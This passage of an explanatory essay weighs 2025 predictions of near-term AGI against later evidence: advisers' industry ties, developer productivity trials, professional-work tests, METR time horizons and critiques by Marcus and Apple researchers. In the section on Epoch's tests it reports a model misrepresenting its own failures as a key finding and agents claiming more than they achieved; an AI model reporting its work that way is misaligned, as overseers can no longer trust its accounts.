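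### Was Buchanan an independent witness?

Klein stressed Buchanan's independence. In *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away*, Belshaw quotes Klein telling listeners that Buchanan "is not a guy working for an A.I. lab" and so was not taking the labs' money to spread the news.

By May 30, 2025, less than three months later, Buchanan was advising Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, reported that day for the news site Semafor that Buchanan had been working for the company "on safety and other issues," but did not say when the work began. His account does not contradict what Klein said on March 4, but it leaves open whether Buchanan and Anthropic were already talking then.

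Several colleagues made the same move. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reports that Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on economic policy in the White House and then run the AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in March, the month of Klein's episode. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, joined the company's national security team. Buchanan names him first among the people behind the chip controls. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* describes an advisory group that includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, Christopher Fonzone, a senior lawyer in the Biden administration, and Richard Fontaine, who once advised the Republican senator John McCain.

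Albergotti reported that Trump administration officials complained about the hires at a White House meeting, at a time when Anthropic was lobbying against a federal bill to override state AI laws. Anthropic declined to comment to Albergotti. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later made the complaint publicly, alleging that Biden's AI staff had gone straight to Anthropic when the Biden administration ended. The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump’s War Department* repeats the accusation.

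The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) describes how Buchanan entered government, drawing on records the paper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the records, Jason Matheny, then a White House official, brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Matheny had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Buchanan ran a project on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month.

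The paper focused on the center's funding, nearly all of which came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had complained to federal agencies that arrangements like this let AI companies shape policy from the inside.

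Buchanan told the paper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The paper asked RAND, the research organization that Matheny now runs, for comment and printed no reply. The paper also cautioned that ties to the center do not mean that its donors dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often give to people who already agree with them.

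The records show that Moskovitz's foundation supported the center that supplied two White House officials, and that Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, backed Anthropic, which one of those officials later advised. They do not show the foundation paying for Buchanan's work in the White House, where taxpayers covered his salary. Anthropic's interests also could not have produced his views on computing power, because he published them before the company existed.

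Buchanan's later work for Anthropic weakens Klein's use of him as an outside source confirming what the AI companies were saying. A former official whose most likely next clients are AI companies has some reason to stay on good terms with them, even before anyone makes an offer. The work does not show that he slanted his testimony in March, because a company would naturally choose policy advisers who sincerely share its outlook.

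The bigger problem is that Buchanan's reasons came from insiders' research. Amodei and others who went on to found Anthropic wrote the paper he calls the strongest technical signal of 2020. Buchanan is therefore not a completely separate observer who concluded that AGI was close. He is an informed outsider who read the insiders' research early, believed it, and watched it hold up for five years, which is worth something, but less than an independent finding.

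Buchanan also has a reputation at stake. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites the Klein interview while arguing that Washington, under both Biden and Trump, has acted as "chief enabler" of the companies' race to AGI. On that view, he is a participant defending a policy. He is certainly proud of the chip controls, which look wiser as AI becomes more powerful.

Since becoming an adviser to Anthropic, Ben Buchanan has usually disclosed the role. He told ChinaTalk that he advised Anthropic "and other cyber and AI companies," and on Practical AI he called Anthropic "the company I advise, but I do not speak for." His biography for a Harvard event, the Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy* (2026), lists his government and university posts but not his advisory work.

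### What they have said since

Sullivan, now a professor at Harvard, is much less sure about AGI than the Axios column might suggest. In August 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, the host asked how soon he expected very powerful AI. Sullivan said the government should plan for it as "a distinct possibility" within a couple of years, and that he had taken this seriously in office. But he did not think it was inevitable, or certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because "super smart people" argued both ways.

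As national security adviser, Sullivan met the heads of all the leading AI companies, as well as skeptical technologists, investors and academics. AI demonstrations early in his term impressed him, though he used the tools far less then than he does now. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published "AI 2027," Sullivan read it, sent it to many people and called some of them to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists told him it was entirely credible, and others said it was less so.

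Sullivan's answer is hard to reconcile with the Times's headline. As national security adviser, he would have been among the first to hear if the government had known that AGI was coming, but he came away thinking that the experts disagreed. His answer does support the columnists' call to prepare, because an event can be worth preparing for even if its probability is well below 50 percent. Sullivan's case for preparing, unlike Klein's, would still hold if 2028 passed without AGI.

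By February 2026 Sullivan had set out the uncertainty more formally. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), he discussed a Foreign Affairs article, written with Tal Feldman, that describes eight possible worlds. In the first, superintelligence is close, the country that gets there first is hard to catch, and China is racing for it. Sullivan said the heads of major American AI labs would say we live in this world, but he did not say so himself. In another, rivals can quickly copy each advance, and he called this "totally credible" too. Asked about robots and other physical uses of AI, he said that researchers disagreed over whether language models would be enough, that he was in no position to judge who was right, and that the United States should bet on both approaches.

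Sullivan has admitted to moving too slowly in office, though on rare earths rather than AGI. In *Jake Sullivan*, a ChinaTalk interview from November 2025, he says there was "not enough alacrity in our administration" in addressing America's dependence on China for these metals, which are used in magnets and electronics.

Buchanan has revised his views less. In late 2025, he told ChinaTalk that he would not change much about the chip controls except to do more, sooner. He would have restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component that advanced AI chips need, well before the administration did in December 2024. He conceded that in 2023 and 2024 the technology was not yet good enough to show how intelligence agencies should reorganize around it. He had become more confident about the pace of progress, saying that he saw no sign of a slowdown and that progress was, if anything, accelerating.

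His main example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a better way to multiply matrices, the basic operation in training AI models. He called it the best evidence so far of AI helping to build better AI. One improved calculation is narrow evidence for such a large claim, but he appears to have been right about the direction, since METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

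He changed his mind most visibly on hacking, the subject he knew best before he took up AI. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said that AI was starting to find unknown flaws in software, and warned twice against overhyping it. A few months later, on Practical AI, he said that researchers were now getting the answer to a question they had asked for decades. He cited about 500 serious flaws, some possibly decades old, that Anthropic reported its own AI model had found in open-source software.

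## What columnists and programmers reported from using the tools

Klein and Roose also based their case partly on using the products themselves, and readers could check this part by opening a chatbot. In the version of his column that the Oman Observer ran, Roose wrote that he found the systems' visible improvement "just as persuasive as expert opinion" and thought it fairly obvious to anyone who used them.

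### Klein's Deep Research report

Klein's main example took up two sentences of his episode. He had asked Deep Research for a report on the tensions between today's polarized national parties and the Madisonian constitution, which divides power among institutions meant to check one another. In the passage Read quotes, he said the report it produced in minutes was "at least the median" of what teams he had worked with could have produced in days.

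He was a good judge of this report because he had published a book on polarization in 2020 and had years of experience with research that other people did for him. He also claimed only that the report matched the work of a middling team. But he was comparing it with his memory of many other reports, and he knew that a machine had written it. No team wrote a report on the same question for him to compare it with.

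The topic probably helped too. A reader commenting on Read's newsletter pointed out that Wikipedia has many long summaries of subjects like this, which a program that can search the web can draw on. Marcus noted that even the most favorable reviews of Deep Research found no "signs of originality." The lack of originality matters a great deal for AGI, but less for Klein's comparison, since the median research memo isn't original either.

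Roose repeated the claim ten days later but made it broader. Klein had talked about one report, while Roose wrote that Deep Research's "outputs" were at least as good as those of the median human researcher Klein had worked with. A reader of Roose's column would think Klein had tried the product many times and was describing its usual quality. Klein also called it "slightly damning" that the Biden White House had not used Anthropic's Claude for its confidential memos. Marcus, who considers all language models a security risk, thought this was the low point of the episode.

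### What a personal trial can show

A single good report can prove that a capability exists. If Klein correctly judged the report he received, a program could write a competent brief on constitutional politics by early 2025.

One impressive result is weak evidence of how often a product fails. A tool that writes a good report half the time has an even chance of impressing someone who tries it once. Longer runs of success are also weaker evidence than people tend to expect. A tool that fails one time in seven will still get through 20 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. People who try a new product rarely keep count, so they may remember the report that amazed them and forget the two they stopped reading halfway through.

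The result can also depend on the task. Marcus cites Colin Fraser, who tested o3, the OpenAI model behind Deep Research, and said it had "failed miserably" every time he asked for something verifiable. Marcus concedes that Fraser was trying to make it fail, whereas Klein asked for something he wanted and got a good answer. Both could have been describing the same system accurately, but neither account indicates what error rate an ordinary user should expect.

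Read worried that Deep Research's format hid its weaknesses from users, drawing on a remark by Narayanan. Narayanan thought people were repeating a mistake they had made with early chatbots, when fluent conversation led them to overlook the limits. Willison made a similar point in a friendlier review, saying the product was well worth exploring but warning readers "not to fall for its surface-level charm."

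In *The Deep Research problem* (2025), Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, examined a sample report that OpenAI had published to promote Deep Research. The report covered smartphones, a market he had followed for years, and he noticed that its figures for Japan gave the iPhone far too large a share. One of the cited sources measured web traffic, which is a poor guide to how many people own each kind of phone. Evans argued that a slightly lower error rate would not fix the problem, because a reader who knows that some numbers in a table are wrong, but not which ones, has to check them all.

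This is a strong objection to using Deep Research for market data. It is weaker against Klein's report, which was useful mostly for how it organized an argument he could assess himself. Evans caught the error only because he already knew the subject. A columnist reading about his own specialty is therefore close to the best case for such a tool, while the people who would save the most time with it are those who don't know the subject.

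Read made a different objection in a footnote. He noticed that Klein's example was of how AI might replace "people who work for him" rather than Klein himself. Read thought the technology tended to make people "think like bosses," though he didn't want to make too much of an off-the-cuff remark. His objection is partly a joke, but it points to a real gap in the evidence. Someone who commissions research sees the finished memo and little of the work behind it. The researcher who spent days on that memo can also answer questions about it, remember it next month, and say that the original question was a bad one. Klein's trial compared two documents, which isn't enough to show that a program could do the researcher's job.

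### Programmers and Y Combinator's start-ups

Roose had tried more things than Klein. He did not let AI write his columns, but he used it to prepare for interviews, summarize research papers and build small apps that helped with his administrative work. He said none of this had been possible a few years earlier. The apps are the most telling of these uses, because a journalist who isn't a professional programmer can see whether an app works but can't tell whether a summary of a paper he hasn't read is accurate.

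He advised readers to talk to a programmer for more evidence. A year or two earlier, he wrote, AI coding tools mostly helped people work faster. Now software engineers told him that AI did most of their coding and that their job increasingly felt like supervising it.

As evidence, he cited Jared Friedman, a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator, who said a quarter of the start-ups in its current group were using AI to write nearly all their code. Jared Friedman said that a year earlier such a company would have built its product from scratch, "but now 95% of it is built by an AI."

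The 95% applies only to that quarter of the group, not to start-up code in general. The founders were also doing about the easiest kind of programming for an AI system, because their products were small and new, with little existing code to break and few customers to upset. And Y Combinator owns shares in these companies, so it benefits if investors think they are unusually efficient.

Even if the numbers are exactly right, they measure only how much of the code AI wrote, and writing code is only part of the work. Programmers also decide what to build, work out why it fails, and check that a change in one place hasn't broken something in another. A founder could type 5% of the code and still spend the whole day on the product. The figures do show that founders with money at stake trusted AI to write most of their code, which would have been hard to believe in 2022. They don't measure how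 much faster the founders were working.

Read had said he found AI "extremely useful" for making and cleaning up transcripts and for finding words on the tip of his tongue, but acknowledged that he and everyone like him might be wrong about how much time they were saving.

### METR's trials with software developers

The nonprofit METR was testing how AI tools affected experienced programmers' productivity when the columns came out. Its *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, published in July 2025, describes an experiment that ran from February to June, so the developers had much the same tools as the engineers Roose was talking to.

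METR recruited 16 programmers who had spent years working on large open-source projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 jobs that their projects needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, averaging about two hours each. For each job, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use any AI tool or had to work without generative AI. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude models. The programmers recorded their screens, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

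Random assignment matters because programmers normally choose when to use AI. If they save it for jobs that suit it, those jobs will look quick whether or not the AI is helping.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but a speed-up near 20% is very unlikely. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning for forecasts, and they were further off than the developers, predicting savings of nearly 40%.

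The recordings suggest that the time went into writing instructions, waiting for the AI, and reading its output. Developers wrote fewer lines themselves, but they accepted less than half of the code the AI produced. They knew their projects so well that explaining a change could take longer than making it. It is less clear why they thought they were faster. One guess is that supervising takes less effort than writing, and that people underestimate how long easier work takes.

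The METR result weakens only the claims about speed in Roose's column. Programmers can hardly be wrong about whether AI wrote most of their code. But the METR developers had used the tools for months on work they knew well, and they still misjudged whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down. The Anthropic employees who told METR in 2026 that AI made them about 12 times faster were also estimating their own speed, though they were using far better models.

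The trial does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general. It had only sixteen participants, about half of whom had never used Cursor before, and experts working on code they know thoroughly have the least to gain from help. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou, Cihon and colleagues (2023) had tested almost the opposite case. They asked freelance programmers to write a simple web server from scratch, and those with GitHub's Copilot assistant finished about 56% faster. Y Combinator's founders were building small, new products, so they were probably closer to that group than to METR's.

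METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. This time AI seemed to speed developers up. Those returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

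METR didn't trust the new numbers much either, because its method no longer worked properly. Any job a developer submitted might have to be done without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some jobs they didn't want to do that way. The missing jobs were probably the ones where AI helped most, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put off some people who disliked working without AI. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it could not tell from the data by how much.

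Programmers' reluctance to work without the tools shows how much they had come to like them, but given the results of the first trial, it should not be read as a measure of how fast they worked.

### Grading AI systems on professional work

METR's trials timed people using AI. Klein's comparison was about the quality of work AI produced by itself, which several groups have since tested more carefully than he could.

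OpenAI, which makes Deep Research, published one such test in the fall of 2025. *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks typical of their work, and other experts compared the AI's version with a human's without being told which was which. The paper found that the best models were "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality" and had been improving roughly linearly. Experts with 14 years' experience are a tougher comparison than a median team, so the result supports Klein, although it comes from the company selling the product. But the models received clear instructions and the files they needed, whereas much of the effort in a real research assignment goes into finding out what the client wants and where the information is.

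Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried to include that effort by testing models on its own staff's work. In the first test, described in *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI three of his own tasks. He decided in advance to count a task as completed only if he would want to use the result in practice. One task was to rebuild the web interface for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The AI failed all three, although Ho expected that to change before the end of the decade.

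By October 2026 Epoch had turned this into a larger test with 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that each of six models got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would, then had one attempt at each task with no human help. The graders used the criteria Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over.

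The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. If an employee had submitted any of these pieces of work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

Some of the failures would be easy to miss for a manager who read only the write-up. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", found a similar gap that month between what AI achieved and what it said it had achieved. Owen and Bye asked AI agents to invent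 a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gains, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November, which is the closest anyone has come to a systematic version of Klein's comparison. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than the other best-known models, finishing 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. Epoch's index of benchmark scores would not have predicted this gap, because the two models are roughly level on it.

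Klein's claim holds up better against this than the headline result suggests. He said Deep Research matched the median of his teams, and a median team's first draft often gets many comments too, while Epoch's standard is for finished work. Two Claude models also matched a paid contractor at analyzing a data center, a research task with a definite answer. By then, Epoch had dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

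The results give less support to the idea that a model that can write a good report can replace a researcher. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the findings that mattered. They were far stronger than the model Klein had used 20 months earlier, but they were weakest at the parts of research that are hardest to judge from a polished memo. Asking another AI system to check the work would not obviously help, since the models also preferred their own output to better work by Epoch's staff.

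## Test scores, trend lines and tests the models failed

Roose supported his impression of fast progress with one parenthetical test result. The Oman Observer copy of his column gives the scores on AIME 2024, a set of very hard competition problems, as 9% for OpenAI's standard model GPT-4o and 74% for its reasoning model o1, which came out several months later. Marcus also relied on tests, but ones that the models had failed.

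### Roose's mathematics scores

AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. The 2024 contest had two versions with 15 problems each. Of those 30 problems, GPT-4o got about 3 right and o1 got about 22. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. Luck can't explain a gap this wide, even on a test this short. If the models were equally good and their 25 correct answers had fallen at random among their 60 attempts, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 22 would occur about once in a million times.

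A more serious worry is that o1's training data included the problems, a risk known as data contamination. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains this risk in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had memorized some of the earlier answers.

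OpenAI gives October 2023 as the end of the training data for both GPT-4o and o1, a few months before students sat AIME 2024. GPT-4o's score of 3 out of 30 doesn't look like memorization either. But companies don't publish everything they use in the later stages of training, and Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues compared models across contests in *MathArena* (2025) and found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. The best models still did impressively on newer and harder contests. Leakage may have inflated some AIME 2024 scores, but the models did get better at competition mathematics.

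The implications of that improvement for other kinds of work are less clear. A competition problem has one short answer that a program can check, which suits reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new direction for research. Roose's example therefore came from one of the areas where the new training method worked best. A student who improved from 3 problems to 22 would probably have become better at physics too, but Mitchell warns that one skill is a much poorer guide to another in AI systems than in people.

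### METR's time horizons

On March 19, five days after Roose's column, METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study meant to put all AI progress in software on one scale. The researchers rated each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. They then worked out the task length at which each model fails half the time, and called this the model's time horizon.

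The study used 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, including fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours). The other seven were eight-hour problems in machine learning research.

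METR timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience as they made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. It set each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For 21 tasks without usable attempts, the researchers estimated the time. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

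To turn these results into a time horizon, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. It gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than these 50% horizons. If five times is typical, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

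*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that success rates fall on longer tasks because a system has a constant chance of going wrong for each minute the task would take a person. If so, a model with a one-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. By the time of Klein's and Roose's columns, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about an hour. Across the leading models in the study, the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

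If the trend continues, going from one hour to a working month, or about 167 hours, would take about 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take 52 months and end in mid-2029, which is also the study's central estimate. The trend looked faster from 2024 on, and at four months per doubling it would take 30 months and end around September 2027. The faster pace would fit Klein's two to three years, while the slower one would end after Trump's term. Both dates are for software tasks that a model completes half the time, which Kwa and colleagues distinguish from AGI.

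The faster pace has turned out to be more accurate. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimates using a larger set of 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The first four rows below come from that revision, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
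| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in mid-January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, that forecast looked much too low. The last interval in the table is wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of METR's tasks, so few were hard enough to show its limit. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

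METR published harder tests in November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure." According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached time horizons of about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The models had gone from one hour to 40, which is 5.3 doublings, in about 20 months. Two more doublings would bring them to a working month, around the middle of 2027 if the pace holds.

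### How far to trust the trend

METR's tasks are much tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a program must be able to score every task, that none involves dealing with other people or AI systems, and that few are ruined by a single mistake. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and thinks METR should have made this its main result. METR replies that performance on the messier half was rising at a similar rate. This is a good defense of the trend, but only for tasks that a program can grade.

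Witkin's stronger criticism is of how METR measured the time humans take. METR recruited people mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and the main set of tasks averaged about three successful attempts each. It paid by the hour, which rewards slowness, although it also offered bonuses for speed. The contractors didn't know the code they worked on. On problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff. An hour of contractor time might therefore be only 3 to 12 minutes for someone who knows the project.

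METR replies that an error of this kind changes the height of the line but not its slope. If every horizon were really a tenth of the reported figure, reaching any given length would take 3.3 more doublings, or 23 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster one. That delay would matter a great deal to Klein's forecast, but the trend would remain. Witkin responds that the errors may not be uniform. Experts might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case the models' progress would be slower than it looks.

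ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added uncertainty about how long people take on each task to METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check could not rule out that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would change the doubling time. The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

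Other flaws seem to affect single estimates more than the overall trend. Witkin calculates that around a third of the tasks in the main set have public solutions, which models may have memorized. *how to game the metr plot* argues that a company could improve its result by training on a few topics, because only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. METR (2026) found a mistake in its own statistics that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%.

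In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether equal steps on METR's scale mean equal progress. They estimated from the data how much harder tasks become for AI as the time people need to complete them increases. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so an increase in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 represents much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their finding makes some of the progress between GPT-4 and early 2025 look less impressive, but not the progress since the columns, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already above 30 minutes.

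The most direct challenge came in November 2026, when *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style time-horizon estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models of September 2026, Naam's extrapolation gives nearly 27 hours, while the internal figures come to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

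Part of this gap may come from whose time is used to measure task length. If the companies compared their models with employees who knew the work, METR's own factor of 5 to 18 would account for much of the gap. Messier work could explain the remaining difference of roughly two to eight times. The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam had to estimate METR horizons from a different index of benchmark scores. Still, the comparison is a strong reason not to read "a 27-hour horizon" as "can do three days of an employee's work."

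In a January reply to critics and enthusiasts, METR (2026), one of the study's main authors wrote that people overstate the precision of the numbers, and admitted having "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Doubling a horizon doesn't double how much work AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace, though both enthusiasts and people worried about catastrophe have used it as if it did.

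METR's November tests included some tasks that depend on judgment. Models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton skeptics, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, and welcomed the move toward more creative tests.

### Marcus's four missing abilities

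The two to three years in which Marcus saw "almost zero chance" of AGI end in March 2028. In his reply to Klein, Marcus listed four abilities that AGI would need and that language models lacked:

- applying an abstract rule to new cases, however different they are from the training examples;
- reasoning reliably with abstractions;
- keeping track of individual people and things, and their properties, without hallucinating;
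- understanding complex grammar and meaning.

He had published the same list in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, and said that nobody had since found a principled solution to any of the four problems. Reaching AGI within three years would therefore require solving all of them at once, which he compared to a miracle. He thought it much more likely that some would be solved in that time and others would take longer. He did not think any of them was impossible.

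The argument depends on whether these are four problems or one. Suppose, with generous invented odds, that each had an even chance of being solved within three years. The chance of solving all four would be one in sixteen if the solutions were independent, but one in two if a single advance would fix them all. Marcus also required a "principled" solution, but the definition of AGI he accepted from Buchanan requires only that a system can do the tasks. A system that made errors less and less often might eventually meet that definition, even if nobody solved the underlying problem.

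Marcus's clearest example was multiplication. He printed a grid showing how often OpenAI's o1-mini correctly multiplied two numbers as they grew longer. Many of the cells for long numbers, such as 20 digits by 19, were red, which marked failures. The method for multiplying is the same at any length, so a system that had learned it should be able to multiply longer numbers too. Marcus anticipated the objection that people also make arithmetic errors. He was using arithmetic to test generalization, because AI companies don't disclose their training data, and in most subjects outsiders can't tell whether a model has worked out an answer or remembered it.

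But a red cell doesn't prove the model lacks the rule. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit multiplications, not counting the additions. A system that got each one right 99% of the time would get all 400 right less than 2% of the time, and at 99.9% it would succeed about two times in three. The grid shows a real defect, unreliability, but a small improvement at each step could turn much of it green. In the results Marcus cited, o1 also did better than GPT-4o, though he suspected that OpenAI had trained o1 specially on mathematics.

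The defect also matters less when a model can use a calculator or write a short program. Marcus sees the use of such tools as an admission that language models are only part of the solution. He may be right, but Klein and Roose were predicting what AI systems would be able to do, and those systems include language models that use tools.

### Apple's word problems and puzzles

Marcus also cited Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which tested whether models could cope with small changes to grade-school word problems. The researchers changed the names and numbers in problems from a popular benchmark. Scores varied between versions, although the reasoning needed was the same. When the researchers added a detail that made no difference to the answer, accuracy fell by up to 65%.

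In one of these problems, which Mitchell quotes, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Schoolchildren make such mistakes too. The strongest model in the study, o1-preview, lost much less accuracy than the weakest. The result is good evidence that high scores on the original problems overstated the models' understanding, but weaker evidence that better models would keep making the mistake.

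In June 2025, three months after the columns, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published a follow-up, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767.

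The reasoning models beat standard ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help much.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a rebuttal by Alex Lawsen that lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author, found problems with the test. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving them. The longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the limit on a model's output. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves, instead of a full list of moves, they could solve the 15-disk puzzle.

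The impossible puzzles were a mistake by Apple. Output limits are only a partial explanation, because some of the failures came at sizes where the full solution would have fit. The program is the most interesting result, since it suggests that the models had learned the method but could not reliably carry it out by hand for a thousand steps. The weakness and its remedy are much the same as in the multiplication grid.

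### Mitchell's analogies

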